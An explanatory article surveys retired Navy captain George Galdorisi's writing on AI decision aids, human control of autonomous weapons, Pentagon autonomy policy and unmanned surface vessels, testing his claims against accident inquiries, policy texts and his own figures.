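# George Galdorisi on artificial intelligence, autonomy and naval warfare

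## Who is George Galdorisi, and how did he come to write about military AI?

George Galdorisi (born 1948) is a retired United States Navy captain who writes about naval technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed vessels and aircraft. He argues that the American armed forces must adopt AI quickly because China and Russia are already doing so, and that its best use is to help human commanders make decisions. His usual co-author is Sam Tangredi, another retired captain, who teaches at the US Naval War College. They edited the anthology *AI at War* (2021) and wrote the book *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2024). Galdorisi has master's degrees in oceanography and international relations. He came to AI as a user of military information, after thirty years in the Navy and a second career at a Navy laboratory.

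### Career

Galdorisi graduated from the Naval Academy in 1970 and became a helicopter pilot. According to *Captain George Galdorisi USN-Ret*, a biography from the NHA Historical Society, a naval helicopter group, he helped test the LAMPS Mk III, a helicopter that extends the reach of a warship's sensors, and later commanded two squadrons of them. He then commanded the amphibious ship USS Cleveland and, after that, Amphibious Squadron Seven. In his last operational post, he spent five years as chief of staff to a carrier strike group, an admiral's command built around an aircraft carrier.

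A chief of staff runs the office that filters what reaches the admiral, and Galdorisi's favorite example of useful AI has the same setting, with a strike group commander who wants to know what lies ahead. During that period he also led the American delegation to talks with the Chinese Navy, for three years according to UNCLOS Debate's *George Galdorisi*. The importance of those talks to his writing on Chinese AI is easy to overstate, because he relies on published plans and strategy documents rather than on anything he heard in them.

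He published his first article in 1978, in the Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*, and has since written several hundred. He also writes military fiction, and worked with Dick Couch on the novelization of the film *Act of Valor* and new books in Tom Clancy's Op-Center series.

His civilian career has been in San Diego. Small Wars Journal's *George Galdorisi* lists him as Director for Strategic Assessments and Technical Futures at SPAWAR Systems Center Pacific, since renamed the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific (NIWC Pacific). It is unclear whether he still holds that post. His own biography for a July 2021 briefing listed it. RUSI's *George Galdorisi*, an undated profile on a London defense institute's site, gives it in the present tense and was still online in 2026. The Coronado News' *George Galdorisi*, his author page at a paper in the California town where he lives, omits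 the post. That page includes a column written after Admiral Lisa Franchetti took over the Navy in late 2023, so it is more recent evidence, though he may prefer to keep his employer out of his opinion pieces.

NIWC Pacific is a Navy research and engineering center that works on communications and sensors for military command, the software that joins them, and the unmanned vehicles that carry them. In *AI at War*, their July 2021 briefing, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) counted more than forty active unmanned-systems projects there and more than 400 government scientists and engineers. The center's work on unmanned ground vehicles dates from the 1980s. According to one slide, NIWC Pacific "has enormous equities" in unmanned systems and AI, where "equities" means institutional stakes.

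Galdorisi's articles often carry a disclaimer, as at Hydro International, that the views are his own and not those of the Navy or the Defense Department. But he writes about technology his employer develops, and his personal and professional roles are not always clearly separate. *Algorithms of Armageddon* (Galdorisi and Tangredi, 2021), a paper that shares its main title with the later book, lists NIWC Pacific as his affiliation and names the center among the leaders of the effort to equip sailors with better decision tools. He may be right when he judges that the technology is ready, but he is judging his own side's work, so it makes sense to look for outside evidence.

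### The terms he uses

Galdorisi rarely separates the technologies he recommends. The 2021 paper repeatedly uses "big data, artificial intelligence and machine learning" as a single phrase, which the authors note people generally shorten to AI. Big data means collections of information too large for a staff to go through by hand, such as the many hours of video from a patrol drone. Machine learning is software that works out its rules from examples, while older software follows rules that a programmer wrote.

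*AI at War* opens with two chapters of definitions. According to The Naval Review's *AI at War* (2021), a review in a British naval journal, they define AI as "the capability of a machine to imitate human behaviour". The reviewer pointed out that this would cover both a radar console that starts tracking an aircraft by itself and a program that weighs intelligence, weapons and rules of engagement for an entire force. Because the definition is so broad, it is hard to know exactly what some of Galdorisi's claims mean. In an interview before the 2024 book, reported in The Coronado Times' *Local Authors Explore Impact of AI in "Algorithms of Armageddon"*, he said the military could put "fairly easy algorithms" to work now. That is plausible for the radar console, but we can't conclude much from it about the force-wide program.

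"Unmanned" and "autonomous" are also easy to confuse. An unmanned system is a vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard ("uncrewed" is the newer official word), though it may well have a pilot controlling it from a thousand miles away. Galdorisi and Tangredi, following the analyst Paul Scharre, define autonomy by the relationship between the machine and its human controller. If an unmanned boat on patrol finds a suspicious ship with a human *in the loop*, the boat stops and waits for instructions. With a human *on the loop*, it continues by itself while somebody watches and can step in. With the human *out of the loop*, it continues and nobody can intervene. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require intelligence. An old contact mine has none, yet once a ship has laid it, no one can stop it from exploding.

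The authors don't quite stick to this. Later in the same paper, they expect autonomy to grow as machines get better at sensing and adjusting to their surroundings, which ties it to what the machine can do. The difference matters for the argument over weapons. If autonomy is a relationship, commanders choose it and can keep close control of even a very capable drone. But if it comes with ability, every improvement in the machine slightly reduces human control.

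Speed is the reason anyone would accept that. Here Galdorisi relies on the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's account of combat decisions: observe, orient, decide, act, then observe again. A side that completes the cycle faster than its enemy gets "inside" the enemy's loop, so the enemy keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Artificial Intelligence*, a review of *AI at War*, Garbee (2021) found the loop to be a common theme of the anthology, with several contributors looking for ways to automate the observing and deciding. Galdorisi and Tangredi want unmanned systems inside the enemy's loop, but they also ask whether Americans are ready for those systems to operate inside "our OODA loops", without waiting for a human decision.

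The last term to define is the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon policy. An offset, according to the 2021 paper, is a way to make up for a disadvantage by shifting the competition to an area where one is stronger. In the 1950s the Soviet bloc had more conventional troops, and President Eisenhower responded with battlefield nuclear weapons. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, so the Pentagon turned to precision weapons, long-range sensors and the networks that link them. The United States never used that combination against the Soviet Union, but in 1991 used it to rout an Iraqi army that had Soviet training and equipment. Since then China and Russia have acquired much of the same technology. The Third Offset, which the Pentagon announced in 2014 and Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work championed, was meant to restore the American lead through AI, autonomy and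 teams of people and machines.

Work divided the teaming into five parts:

- learning systems for jobs too fast for people, such as defense against a large missile raid
- machines that help people make decisions
- equipment that assists the individual fighter, such as exoskeletons
- crewed and unmanned craft that operate together
- networked weapons that can withstand cyberattack

The June 2021 paper calls the networked weapons "autonomous", while the July slides call them "semi-autonomous". That is a large change by the authors' own definitions, since a semi-autonomous machine waits for a human. Their example is a Tomahawk missile, which operators can retarget in flight. It fits neither label well, because operators can redirect it but it doesn't wait for them to do so.

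Galdorisi treats the Third Offset strategy as current policy. The 2021 paper describes it in the present tense, although one of its footnotes cites a RAND history of the strategy whose title dates it to 2014–2018. In 2024 he told The Coronado Times that the military could now start working on the tactics to carry it out.

### *AI at War*

When Galdorisi and Tangredi put the anthology together, they thought naval circles had discussed AI too little, apart from requests for funding, according to *Book Review* in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Tangredi coordinated a Naval War College conference called "Beyond the Hype", which contributed to the book. According to the U.S. Naval War College, he told the audience there that the Defense Department was starting to realize AI "might not be so easy" to apply.

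Tangredi and Galdorisi (2021) brought together more than thirty experts for *AI at War*, which the Naval Institute Press published in April 2021. The experts include Work and Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet. The book has nineteen chapters, a foreword by Admiral James Stavridis, once NATO's top commander in Europe, and an epilogue by Admiral Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. Its library summary describes it as a "case study" of the Navy and Marine Corps with lessons for the other services. The book begins with definitions, then covers the different aims of the United States, Russia and China, the politics of buying AI, and finally the uses of AI in command, surveillance, logistics and the firing of weapons.

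In their introduction to *AI at War*, the two editors say that AI may become the century's most beneficial technology and is "undoubtedly the most hyped" of the past two decades. Galdorisi's own views are otherwise hard to identify in the book. Reviewers who discuss individual chapters choose ones by Tangredi and the invited specialists, so the 2021 paper is a better guide to what Galdorisi thinks.

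The specialists don't all agree, and that is much of the book's value. Harrison Schramm and Bryan Clark want to break the fleet into smaller units that an AI-enabled control system can recombine, so that an opponent is never quite sure what it faces. Michael O'Gara sees a role for AI in matching weapons to targets. Two serving officers, Connor McLemore and Charles Clark, doubt that anyone can build completely trustworthy AI and warn that imperfect AI endangers its users as well as their opponents. Scharre faults the Navy for moving slowly on unmanned strike aircraft. Adam Aycock and William Glenney find nothing yet that would help a commander win a campaign.

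Work and Nina Kollars also disagree about organization. At the conference, Work called for a central authority, such as a bureau of autonomy, arguing that decentralized innovation would never bring urgent change on a large scale. In her chapter, Kollars worries that AI run from the top will stifle sailors' improvisation in combat. McLemore was blunter about the problem with speed at the conference than Galdorisi is in print, warning that if the Navy slows or simplifies its systems so that people can understand them, an enemy that doesn't do the same may gain the advantage.

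The most prominent review of the anthology, Hoffman's *AI at War* (2022) in *Joint Force Quarterly*, called it the most important book on the subject since Scharre's *Army of None* and praised its "healthy skepticism and openness". Hoffman found a clear account of the barriers in it, but no roadmap. He also noted the continuities that the editors stress, none of them peculiar to AI: innovation takes painstaking work, policy needs rigorous analysis, implementation meets friction, ethical worries persist, and people have to learn whether to trust a new technology. Hoffman, a research fellow at the Pentagon's National Defense University, later endorsed the 2024 book as well, so he is a sympathetic reader, but his praise for the anthology is specific enough to take seriously.

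Robbin Laird, a defense analyst, was less enthusiastic. In *The Next Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2021) he recommended the book but stressed that AI only "might" shape the future of war, and he thought the book was really about command and control. He argued that new machines would do little unless the fleet first changed how it operates. He added that the opponents have nuclear weapons, so choosing the right target in a crisis matters at least as much as hitting it quickly. Garbee raised the suspicion that such a book exists to justify spending, but rejected it as unfair because the contributors are open about the technology's limits.

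Six weeks later, the editors, Galdorisi and Tangredi, used stronger language than Laird's "might". They gave a webinar on July 14, 2021 for the Patuxent Partnership, a Maryland group that connects the Navy with industry and universities. Their "bottom line up front" was that big data and AI "will lead the next revolution in military affairs". Most of the practical content was modest, though. They asked what the Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, should do for the people who use it: whether it should send back countless hours of video or alert the operator when it finds a ship, whether it should detect that the ship has left the normal shipping lane, and whether it should then give the commander the pros and cons of moving forward, waiting or retreating. They set a higher bar for a strike on a person, asking how certain the system's identification of the target is and who else might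 die.

On their second-to-last slide, they urged the audience to follow Nike's slogan, "Just Do It". On the last, they put the burden of proof on the military to "first do no harm", as with the Navy's nuclear reactors, and conceded that engineers probably could not remove every ethical problem from AI in weapons. They concluded that the key was to let operators make "better decisions, faster, with fewer people and fewer mistakes".

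## What should AI do for a commander, and what should stay with humans?

Galdorisi wants software to search, sort and compare, and the commander to decide. He wants a person to give approval before a weapon fires. He has defended this division of labor since at least 2015, but his reasons have changed, and his promises about human control have become firmer.

### From crew costs to "augmented intelligence"

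Galdorisi's early case for autonomy was largely about money. *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters* (2016) took its staffing figures for unmanned aircraft from "Keeping Humans in the Loop", an article he and his colleague Rachel Volner had published in *Proceedings* the year before. The Air Force estimated that a Predator needed about 168 people, a Reaper 180 and a Global Hawk 300. A single Predator could also collect enough video in a day to occupy nineteen analysts. Military pay was rising fast, so the services wanted machines that needed fewer people. Galdorisi agreed, but worried that they might make the machines too autonomous. He argued that autonomy had to be "just right" and that engineers had to design it in from the outset, because the public would never accept armed machines that seemed beyond control.

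A year later, Galdorisi (2017), in *Designing Unmanned Systems for Military Use*, compared the search for the right amount of autonomy to Goldilocks tasting porridge. The comparison is reasonable but hard to apply, because an engineer can't work out from "just right" how much autonomy to build. He comes closest to a rule when he discusses weapons, saying that before an unmanned craft fires, it must show its operator the pros and cons, and the operator must be in the loop. On a long ocean patrol, he would let the operator be on the loop instead.

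Galdorisi calls this kind of help augmented intelligence and explains it by comparison with cars. He thought drivers had lost enthusiasm for driverless cars and preferred software that assisted them, so troops would probably want the same. His evidence was thin, because the survey he cited in 2017 was about whether a driverless car should protect its passengers or minimize total deaths, not whether people want to drive. He allowed that tastes might change, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

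Galdorisi's better argument, which doesn't depend on cars, is that commanders remain responsible for what a machine does even when they hand it a decision. He doubts that operators can do their job if they keep wondering what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Galdorisi presented augmented intelligence in the US Army's "Mad Scientist" speaker series in January 2018. He and Volner presented it that November at a conference in Honolulu, in *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ* (2018). The earlier argument had relied on the cost of crews, but the 2021 paper barely mentions that cost and instead emphasizes the need to decide quickly. Galdorisi and Tangredi wrote that captains of the early frigates often had hours or days to make a critical choice, while today's captains have minutes or seconds.

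### The Triton and the armed drone

Their main example is the Triton surveillance drone, scouting for a strike group that may enter the South China Sea. The commander needs to know what is ahead, needs a way to get that information to the flagship, and then has to decide what to do.

Today a Triton's operator watches live video of mostly empty ocean, on flights that can last thirty hours. Software could send only the footage that contains ships, then sort the ships by how much attention they deserve. A vessel deserves little if it is in a shipping lane, has filed a journey plan and is broadcasting on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system that ships use to identify themselves. If it turned sharply out of the lane or had no AIS signal, the Triton would alert the operator.

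The Triton also has to report without revealing where the strike group is. Before launch, the commander decides how much risk of interception to accept. In flight, the software assesses the electronic environment and picks the least vulnerable communication path. If every path is too risky, the aircraft flies back until it can use line-of-sight radio, or perhaps launches a smaller drone to carry the information home. Aboard the flagship, other software compares the commander's options, which include calling on other forces.

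Finding ships in video is a narrow task, and people can check the results, so Galdorisi is probably right that it would save a lot of labor. Sorting them is harder because the enemy can react. A hostile ship could stay in its lane, file a plan and broadcast a false identity, and the operator might then watch it less closely than before. Tangredi himself argued in a May 2021 *Proceedings* essay that accurate, deception-free data would matter more than having the best AI. When the Triton picks its own radio path, it makes the choice alone, within limits the commander set hours earlier, so it isn't acting as a decision aid.

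Comparing the commander's options is the hardest job, but Galdorisi and Tangredi believe the technology for it exists today. Adam Aycock and William Glenney reached a different conclusion in Galdorisi and Tangredi's own anthology, *AI at War*. They had tried to develop an AI system for fleet commanders, an effort they jokingly called "putting Mahan in a box", after the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan. They studied how AI had beaten people at games such as chess, Go and poker, and according to Hoffman found those methods "woefully inadequate" for war, where an enemy hides or corrupts the data, all sides can change the rules, and feedback is slow. Aycock and Glenney found many products for single tactical tasks, but didn't think that together these would give a fleet commander a war-winning advantage.

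AI has improved greatly since Aycock and Glenney wrote, so their verdict on the products is out of date. Their reasons have held up better because most of them are about war. For example, even a far more capable model has few modern fleet battles to learn from. They still wanted the Pentagon to start building decision systems for senior commanders, so they share Galdorisi's goal and differ from him mainly over how close it is.

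Nina Kollars worries that centrally run AI will stifle sailors' improvisation, and better models may not solve that problem. Her concern is a challenge for anyone who wants autonomy designed in from the start. If engineers in San Diego decide which ships trigger an alert, a crew that spots a new enemy trick may have to wait for them to change the software. Galdorisi's 2017 proposal that operators teach the machines their tasks is a partial answer, but he didn't explain who would check what a crew had taught its drone during a war. Hoffman thought Kollars might be underrating AI's own creativity, and that objection is stronger now than it was in 2022.

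Galdorisi's other example is an armed drone whose operators have been watching a suspected terrorist and are waiting for a senior officer's permission to fire. They train the drone to anticipate the officer's questions and answer them with probabilities. The officer may ask how likely it is that this is the right person, and whether that estimate is based on the person's face, voice, pattern of behavior or companions. The officer may also ask who else might die and what happens if they wait.

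It would help the officer to know that a figure of 90 percent came from behavior alone and that nobody had matched the face. But the figure is reliable only if such targets turn out to be the right person about nine times in ten, which can be very hard to establish after a missile strike. Galdorisi's list also includes the presence of known relatives, which the drone may use as evidence that it has found its target, although the missile may kill those relatives too. The same observation can therefore make a strike look both more accurate and more likely to kill other people, which is a good reason to show the officer separate figures for confidence in the target's identity and for the expected harm to others.

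Galdorisi insists that none of this cedes lethal authority to the machine, but he also writes that it would free operators from making real-time decisions in the stress of combat. Both can be true only if the software prepares the case and the officer still examines it. In this example, the officer has time to do so. When Galdorisi and Tangredi presented their paper in June 2021 to Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon research program, Galdorisi made the same concession about ethical problems as in the July webinar and said his center was looking for the best available solution.

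### The accidents

To show that commanders need this help, the 2021 paper lists American military accidents from 1987 to 2017:

- In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 of its crew.
- In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.
- In 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, killing 26.
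- In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine.
- In 2003 Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three.
- In 2017 the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, and seventeen sailors died.

Galdorisi and Tangredi acknowledge that these accidents had multiple causes. But they argue that each ended in tragedy because nobody had properly curated, analyzed and displayed the data in time, and that warfare often moves faster than the human brain can handle.

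The best example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. Fogarty thought stress had probably led them to distort the data without realizing it, and he recommended work on the displays. A clearer presentation of the data might have prevented the shootdown.

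The error on Stark was the opposite one. The crew had tracked the Iraqi jet, and the Navy's investigators concluded that the ship had enough warning and authority to defend itself. But the captain didn't expect an attack, and the Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, was on standby. An aid that warned of attacks more readily would help a ship in Stark's position, but it would also make another mistake like the one on Vincennes more likely. Both captains needed software that could tell a threat from a harmless aircraft more reliably, which is much harder than delivering the same data faster. Galdorisi and Tangredi note that the captain of Vincennes had Stark in mind when he fired, but they don't draw this conclusion.

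The Patriot shootdowns are the most awkward cases for the paper's argument, because there the machine itself was wrong. The paper says that the batteries were in automated mode and should have had a human on the loop. But the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and that the crew, whom the Army had trained to react quickly and trust the system, engaged it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticized how heavily Patriot's operators relied on its automation. People were present, but they believed a decision aid that had processed the data and given them the wrong answer.

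Speed had little to do with several of the others. Greeneville's crew was showing civilian guests an emergency surfacing maneuver in peacetime. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed poor communication among the senior watchstanders and the captain's decision to carry out the maneuver. In 1994 the crew of the radar plane controlling the fighters knew about the helicopters but didn't warn the pilots. In the 2017 collisions, the NTSB found that Fitzgerald's bridge team had failed to act early enough. It blamed the McCain accident mainly on weak Navy oversight, which had left the crew poorly trained. It also faulted McCain's touch-screen steering and throttle controls, and the Navy decided to return to physical throttles.

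John Cordle, cited in one of the paper's footnotes, traced both collisions partly to equipment designed without enough thought for its users. His explanation is better than the paper's. The accidents are a strong argument for good displays and proper training, but they don't show that AI would have prevented most of these deaths.

### What "in the loop" means in Pentagon policy

According to the 2021 paper, military operators "will always be in-the-loop". This goes further than Galdorisi's 2017 essay, which accepted having them on the loop for surveillance, and it conflicts with another passage in the paper. Galdorisi and Tangredi quote Robert Work, who believed that only humans should decide to use lethal force but wanted a machine to protect against attacks at machine speed. A crew facing a salvo of missiles can't stop to approve each shot. Galdorisi and Tangredi agree with Work that machines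 must help in such an attack, so operators can't always be in the loop.

They also describe Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as direction to keep humans in the OODA loop, but it is weaker than that. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, which adds that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in 2012. The current standard, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet this standard by deciding what a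 weapon may attack, where and for how long, without approving each target.

Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. This version also includes Work's exception, so the review doesn't apply to systems that defend bases or crewed vessels from sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

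The directive covers weapons and excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore doesn't apply to the Triton or, apparently, to much of the advisory software that Galdorisi most wants, even when that software helps choose a target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. That could bring decision aids under the same rules as the weapons they support.

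On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the schedule left time for proper analysis. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire involving weapons or targeting recommendations. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

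The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon put heavy pressure on the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Galdorisi's "always" was a forecast about policy, and that policy is much less settled than he implied, though none of this proves that the Pentagon will take people out of the loop.

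### Can anyone exercise control in seconds?

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that having a person approve every shot might not guarantee control, because AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene. Critics see this problem in decision aids as well as in weapons that pick their own targets, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

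A study published in 2024 by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gives some support to the worry. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those who knew the most were less likely to. The participants were members of the public who were not under attack, so the results may not carry over to a trained crew. But they suggest that a short course on a new system could leave operators trusting it too much.

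Someone with ten seconds and one recommendation can do little except accept it or refuse it on instinct. That shouldn't be called control unless the person can check the machine independently or has good grounds for judging when it is likely to be wrong. The captain of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes, and his crew still didn't notice that the airliner was climbing.

Against the fastest attacks, people have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by testing the system, limiting what it may shoot at and deciding when to switch it on. The Triton in Galdorisi's example already works this way when it chooses a radio path within the risk its commander has accepted. He doesn't apply the idea to weapons, for which he relies on an operator to read the pros and cons before firing. A ship's crew with missiles on the way won't have time to do that, though the rule is sensible for a drone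 that has been circling over one man.

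## What does he want the US Navy to do with unmanned vessels?

Galdorisi wants the Navy to send unmanned vessels into waters where it would rather not risk a crew. He wants them to scout coasts, look for mines and carry supplies to Marines ashore, and in his newest articles he also proposes using them for missile strikes. Most of his writing on unmanned vessels is about unmanned surface vessels (USVs), which range from 12-foot boats to 300-foot ships. He also counts on them to enlarge the fleet, because he doubts that the Navy can build and crew enough conventional ships.

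In *The Rise of Autonomous Vehicles*, Galdorisi (2016) told a conference on Pacific sea power that the military wanted unmanned systems mainly to keep people out of danger and to watch an area for long periods. He hardly mentioned fleet size then. He also warned designers not to sacrifice reliability so that a machine could do "just one more thing". He was relying on Thomas Curtin, a University of Washington researcher who had seen missions fail because designers pursued complex tasks and neglected navigation and communication.

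### The hybrid fleet

In February 2022, Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the Navy, announced a goal of expanding the fleet to 500 ships, 350 with crews and 150 without, according to The Cipher Brief. Galdorisi has repeatedly promoted this "hybrid fleet" in his articles. In *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships*, which he wrote for the Center for International Maritime Security in February 2026, he recalls that the Reagan buildup took the Navy to 594 ships in 1987, more than twice as many as it has now.

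His main argument is cost. In the April 2026 issue of *Seapower*, the magazine of the Navy League of the United States (2026), he puts a new destroyer at $2.2 billion and an aircraft carrier at $13 billion, and says the crew accounts for 70 percent of a ship's lifetime operating cost. In February he had written that the crew accounts for 70 percent of the total cost of ownership, which would include building the ship. That is hard to believe, because each sailor on a $2.2 billion destroyer with a crew of about 300 and a life of 35 years would have to cost nearly half a million dollars a year. The saving from removing crews is probably smaller than the February article implies, and unmanned ships still need people to maintain and supervise them.

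The April article sets out four plans for the future fleet. They are the Navy's current shipbuilding plan for 381 crewed ships, the hybrid fleet, the "hedge fleet" and President Trump's "Golden Fleet". Admiral Daryl Caudle, the present head of the Navy, favors the hedge fleet, which would add groups of cheap unmanned craft for particular crises. Galdorisi stresses that all four plans include many USVs. He writes that most observers expect small and medium USVs with missiles to be the Golden Fleet's most important ships in the near term, but he leaves out its battleships. Matt Reisener, writing in the June issue from the Navy League of the United States (2026), describes a Golden Fleet built around 20 to 25 battleships, the first of which would cost about $17 billion each. He notes that they go against the Navy's push for smaller and unmanned vessels. The four plans therefore agree less than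 Galdorisi suggests.

Galdorisi says the Navy should explain what the vessels are for, work out how they will operate with crewed ships, and keep giving sailors prototypes to use. He also wants companies to bring their boats to as many exercises as they can and fix whatever the fleet complains about.

### A scouting mission, step by step

His most detailed plan is in the February 2026 article. In its scenario, an expeditionary strike group, which carries Marines and their landing craft, is 500 nautical miles from shore in the western Pacific. Within 24 hours and without using aircraft, its commander must survey 200 miles of coast and find out whether an enemy has mined the entrance to a bay.

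The commander sends three large USVs, each 200 to 300 feet long and carrying four T38 Devil Rays, which are 38-foot catamarans. Eight of the catamarans have scouting sensors and four have mine-hunting gear. The three large vessels are supervised from one control station on a crewed ship. They sail 250 miles toward the coast, stop, and launch two boats each. Four of these boats survey 50 miles of coast each, and two search the bay for mines. The other six stay aboard, presumably as spares. The six launched boats then return to the large vessels, which rejoin the strike group.

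Galdorisi has the T38s cover the 250 to 300 miles to the coast at 70 to 80 knots (80 to 92 miles an hour). But in his June article he gives the boat's cruising speed as 25 knots and describes 80 as a burst speed. Here is the difference that makes, in hours:

| Stage | His estimate | T38s at 25 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Large vessels sail out and launch the boats | 10–12 | 10–12 |
| T38s travel to the coast | 4–5 | 10–12 |
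| T38s survey the coast and bay | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| **Time until the survey is complete** | **18–22** | **24–29** |
| T38s return to the large vessels | 4–5 | 10–12 |
| Large vessels recover them and rejoin the group | 10–12 | 10–12 |
| **Whole mission** | **32–39** | **44–53** |

At cruising speed the survey would finish at the deadline or up to five hours late. The T38s might be able to hold 70 knots for hours, but he gives no range for them at any speed. He also doesn't explain how the results reach the commander. If the boats transmit from the coast, they may reveal their presence, and if they carry the data back to the large vessels, even his faster schedule takes 22 to 27 hours.

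A slower boat might do nearly as well. The Corsair, a 24-foot USV from the Texas company Saronic, can travel 1,000 nautical miles at 35 knots, according to Erika Fitzpatrick in *Seapower*'s April issue. At that speed the survey would take 21 to 26 hours. These figures support Galdorisi's statement that he is proposing a concept and not a particular boat.

The harder problem is launching and recovering the boats. A reader who commented on the article called it a "very sizeable, unproven assumption" that one USV can launch, recover and probably refuel another. With nobody aboard the large vessel, a jammed cradle or a rough sea could strand several boats. The same reader pointed out that the Navy had already merged its large and medium USV programs into a new one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, so it no longer intended to buy the large vessel in the plan.

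### Supplies and strikes

Galdorisi also wants unmanned boats to bring ammunition, food, water and fuel from ships offshore to Marines who have just landed. The crews who deliver these supplies face enemy fire and any obstacles left in the water. Unmanned boats would spare those crews the danger and free scarce landing craft for other work. In Valiant Shield, a military exercise in the Pacific, the Marines used a 12-foot Mantas boat to bring supplies ashore. It carried only 120 pounds, so Galdorisi wants them to use the T38, which carries 4,500.

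He calculates that four T38s could deliver 18,000 pounds an hour from ships 20 miles offshore, or more than 400,000 pounds a day. But at 25 knots the round trip takes 96 minutes, so they would deliver only about 270,000 pounds a day even if loading and unloading took no time. That would still be a lot of supplies, and more boats could make up the difference.

Galdorisi describes strike in the least detail of the four jobs. In the April article he cites Caudle's suggestion that USVs could give carrier groups more firepower, but he doesn't work through a strike mission as he does for scouting. He also doesn't return to his rule that an operator must be in the loop before an unmanned craft fires.

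### What the autonomy demonstration tested

All these missions need boats that can do more by themselves. Galdorisi's evidence that boats can do this comes from a demonstration that the Pentagon's Joint Staff sponsored in 2025. He described it in *U.S. Navy Pushes 'Edge of the Envelope' to Enhance USV Autonomy*, which *Seapower* published, probably later that year.

Three USVs patrolled in zigzags with cameras, infrared sensors and radar. Each ran software from TurbineOne, a California company, that looked for threat vessels in the sensor data. When one boat found a threat, it alerted the others over a radio network, and all three sped up, overtook the vessel and stayed in formation around it without a person steering them. The threat vessels were stand-ins, and the boats only simulated dealing with them.

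Galdorisi concludes that this kind of autonomy is "field ready", but he leaves out most of what a buyer would need to know. He doesn't report how many attempts the boats made, how often they missed a threat or chased a harmless vessel, or what the weather was like. The software uses machine learning to recognize targets, but he doesn't describe the examples it learned from, and he gives no indication that it kept learning during the demonstration.

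He is more careful in a second article on the same event, AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*. He concedes that one successful demonstration is "insufficient" to justify putting the technology ahead of other defense spending, and asks for larger trials.

### His reliance on one company's boats

The Mantas, the Devil Rays and the three boats in the demonstration all come from Maritime Tactical Systems, or Martac, a small Florida company. Galdorisi gives fair reasons for using Martac's boats in his scouting plan. They come in several sizes with the same basic machinery, while Leidos's 132-foot Sea Hunter is too big for another USV to carry, and the Navy has already committed Textron's mine-hunting boat to a different ship.

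His evidence for how well the boats perform is mostly specifications and a long list of exercises they were used in. The exercises show that the Navy is interested, but not how often the boats broke down or whether a competitor's did better. Seapower's *MARTAC Demonstrates Surveillance Potential of USVs for U.S. Navy* reports that the company owned and operated the boats itself, so the exercises also reveal little about whether ordinary sailors could keep them running.

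Galdorisi has had some contact with Martac. Laird (2020), in *George Galdorisi Talks Maritime Remotes*, says Galdorisi took him to meet the Mantas team on a San Diego pier. Defense.info's *MARTAC Offprint Euronaval* (2022), a trade-show booklet promoting the company, includes an article by Galdorisi, and Martac carries his 500-ship article on its news page. His author notes for that article and the two 2026 *Seapower* pieces mention no connection, and the reader who questioned the launch plan also complained of an undisclosed conflict of interest. None of this shows that Martac has paid him, and an analyst at a Navy laboratory would naturally know the companies in his field. The author notes now call him the laboratory's emeritus director, so he has apparently given up the post.

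### Congress, reliability and the aviators

In *Shaping a Way Ahead for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2021), Galdorisi told fellow helicopter pilots that Congress thought the Navy was buying unmanned vessels before it knew how to use them. A House subcommittee wanted to withhold money for large USVs until the Navy could certify that one would run by itself for 30 straight days. He advised his readers to keep these concerns foremost in mind. In 2026 he wrote that "Congress has a point" and offered his scouting mission as the kind of plan it wanted, saying that the boats in it had already shown the mechanical maturity Congress demanded.

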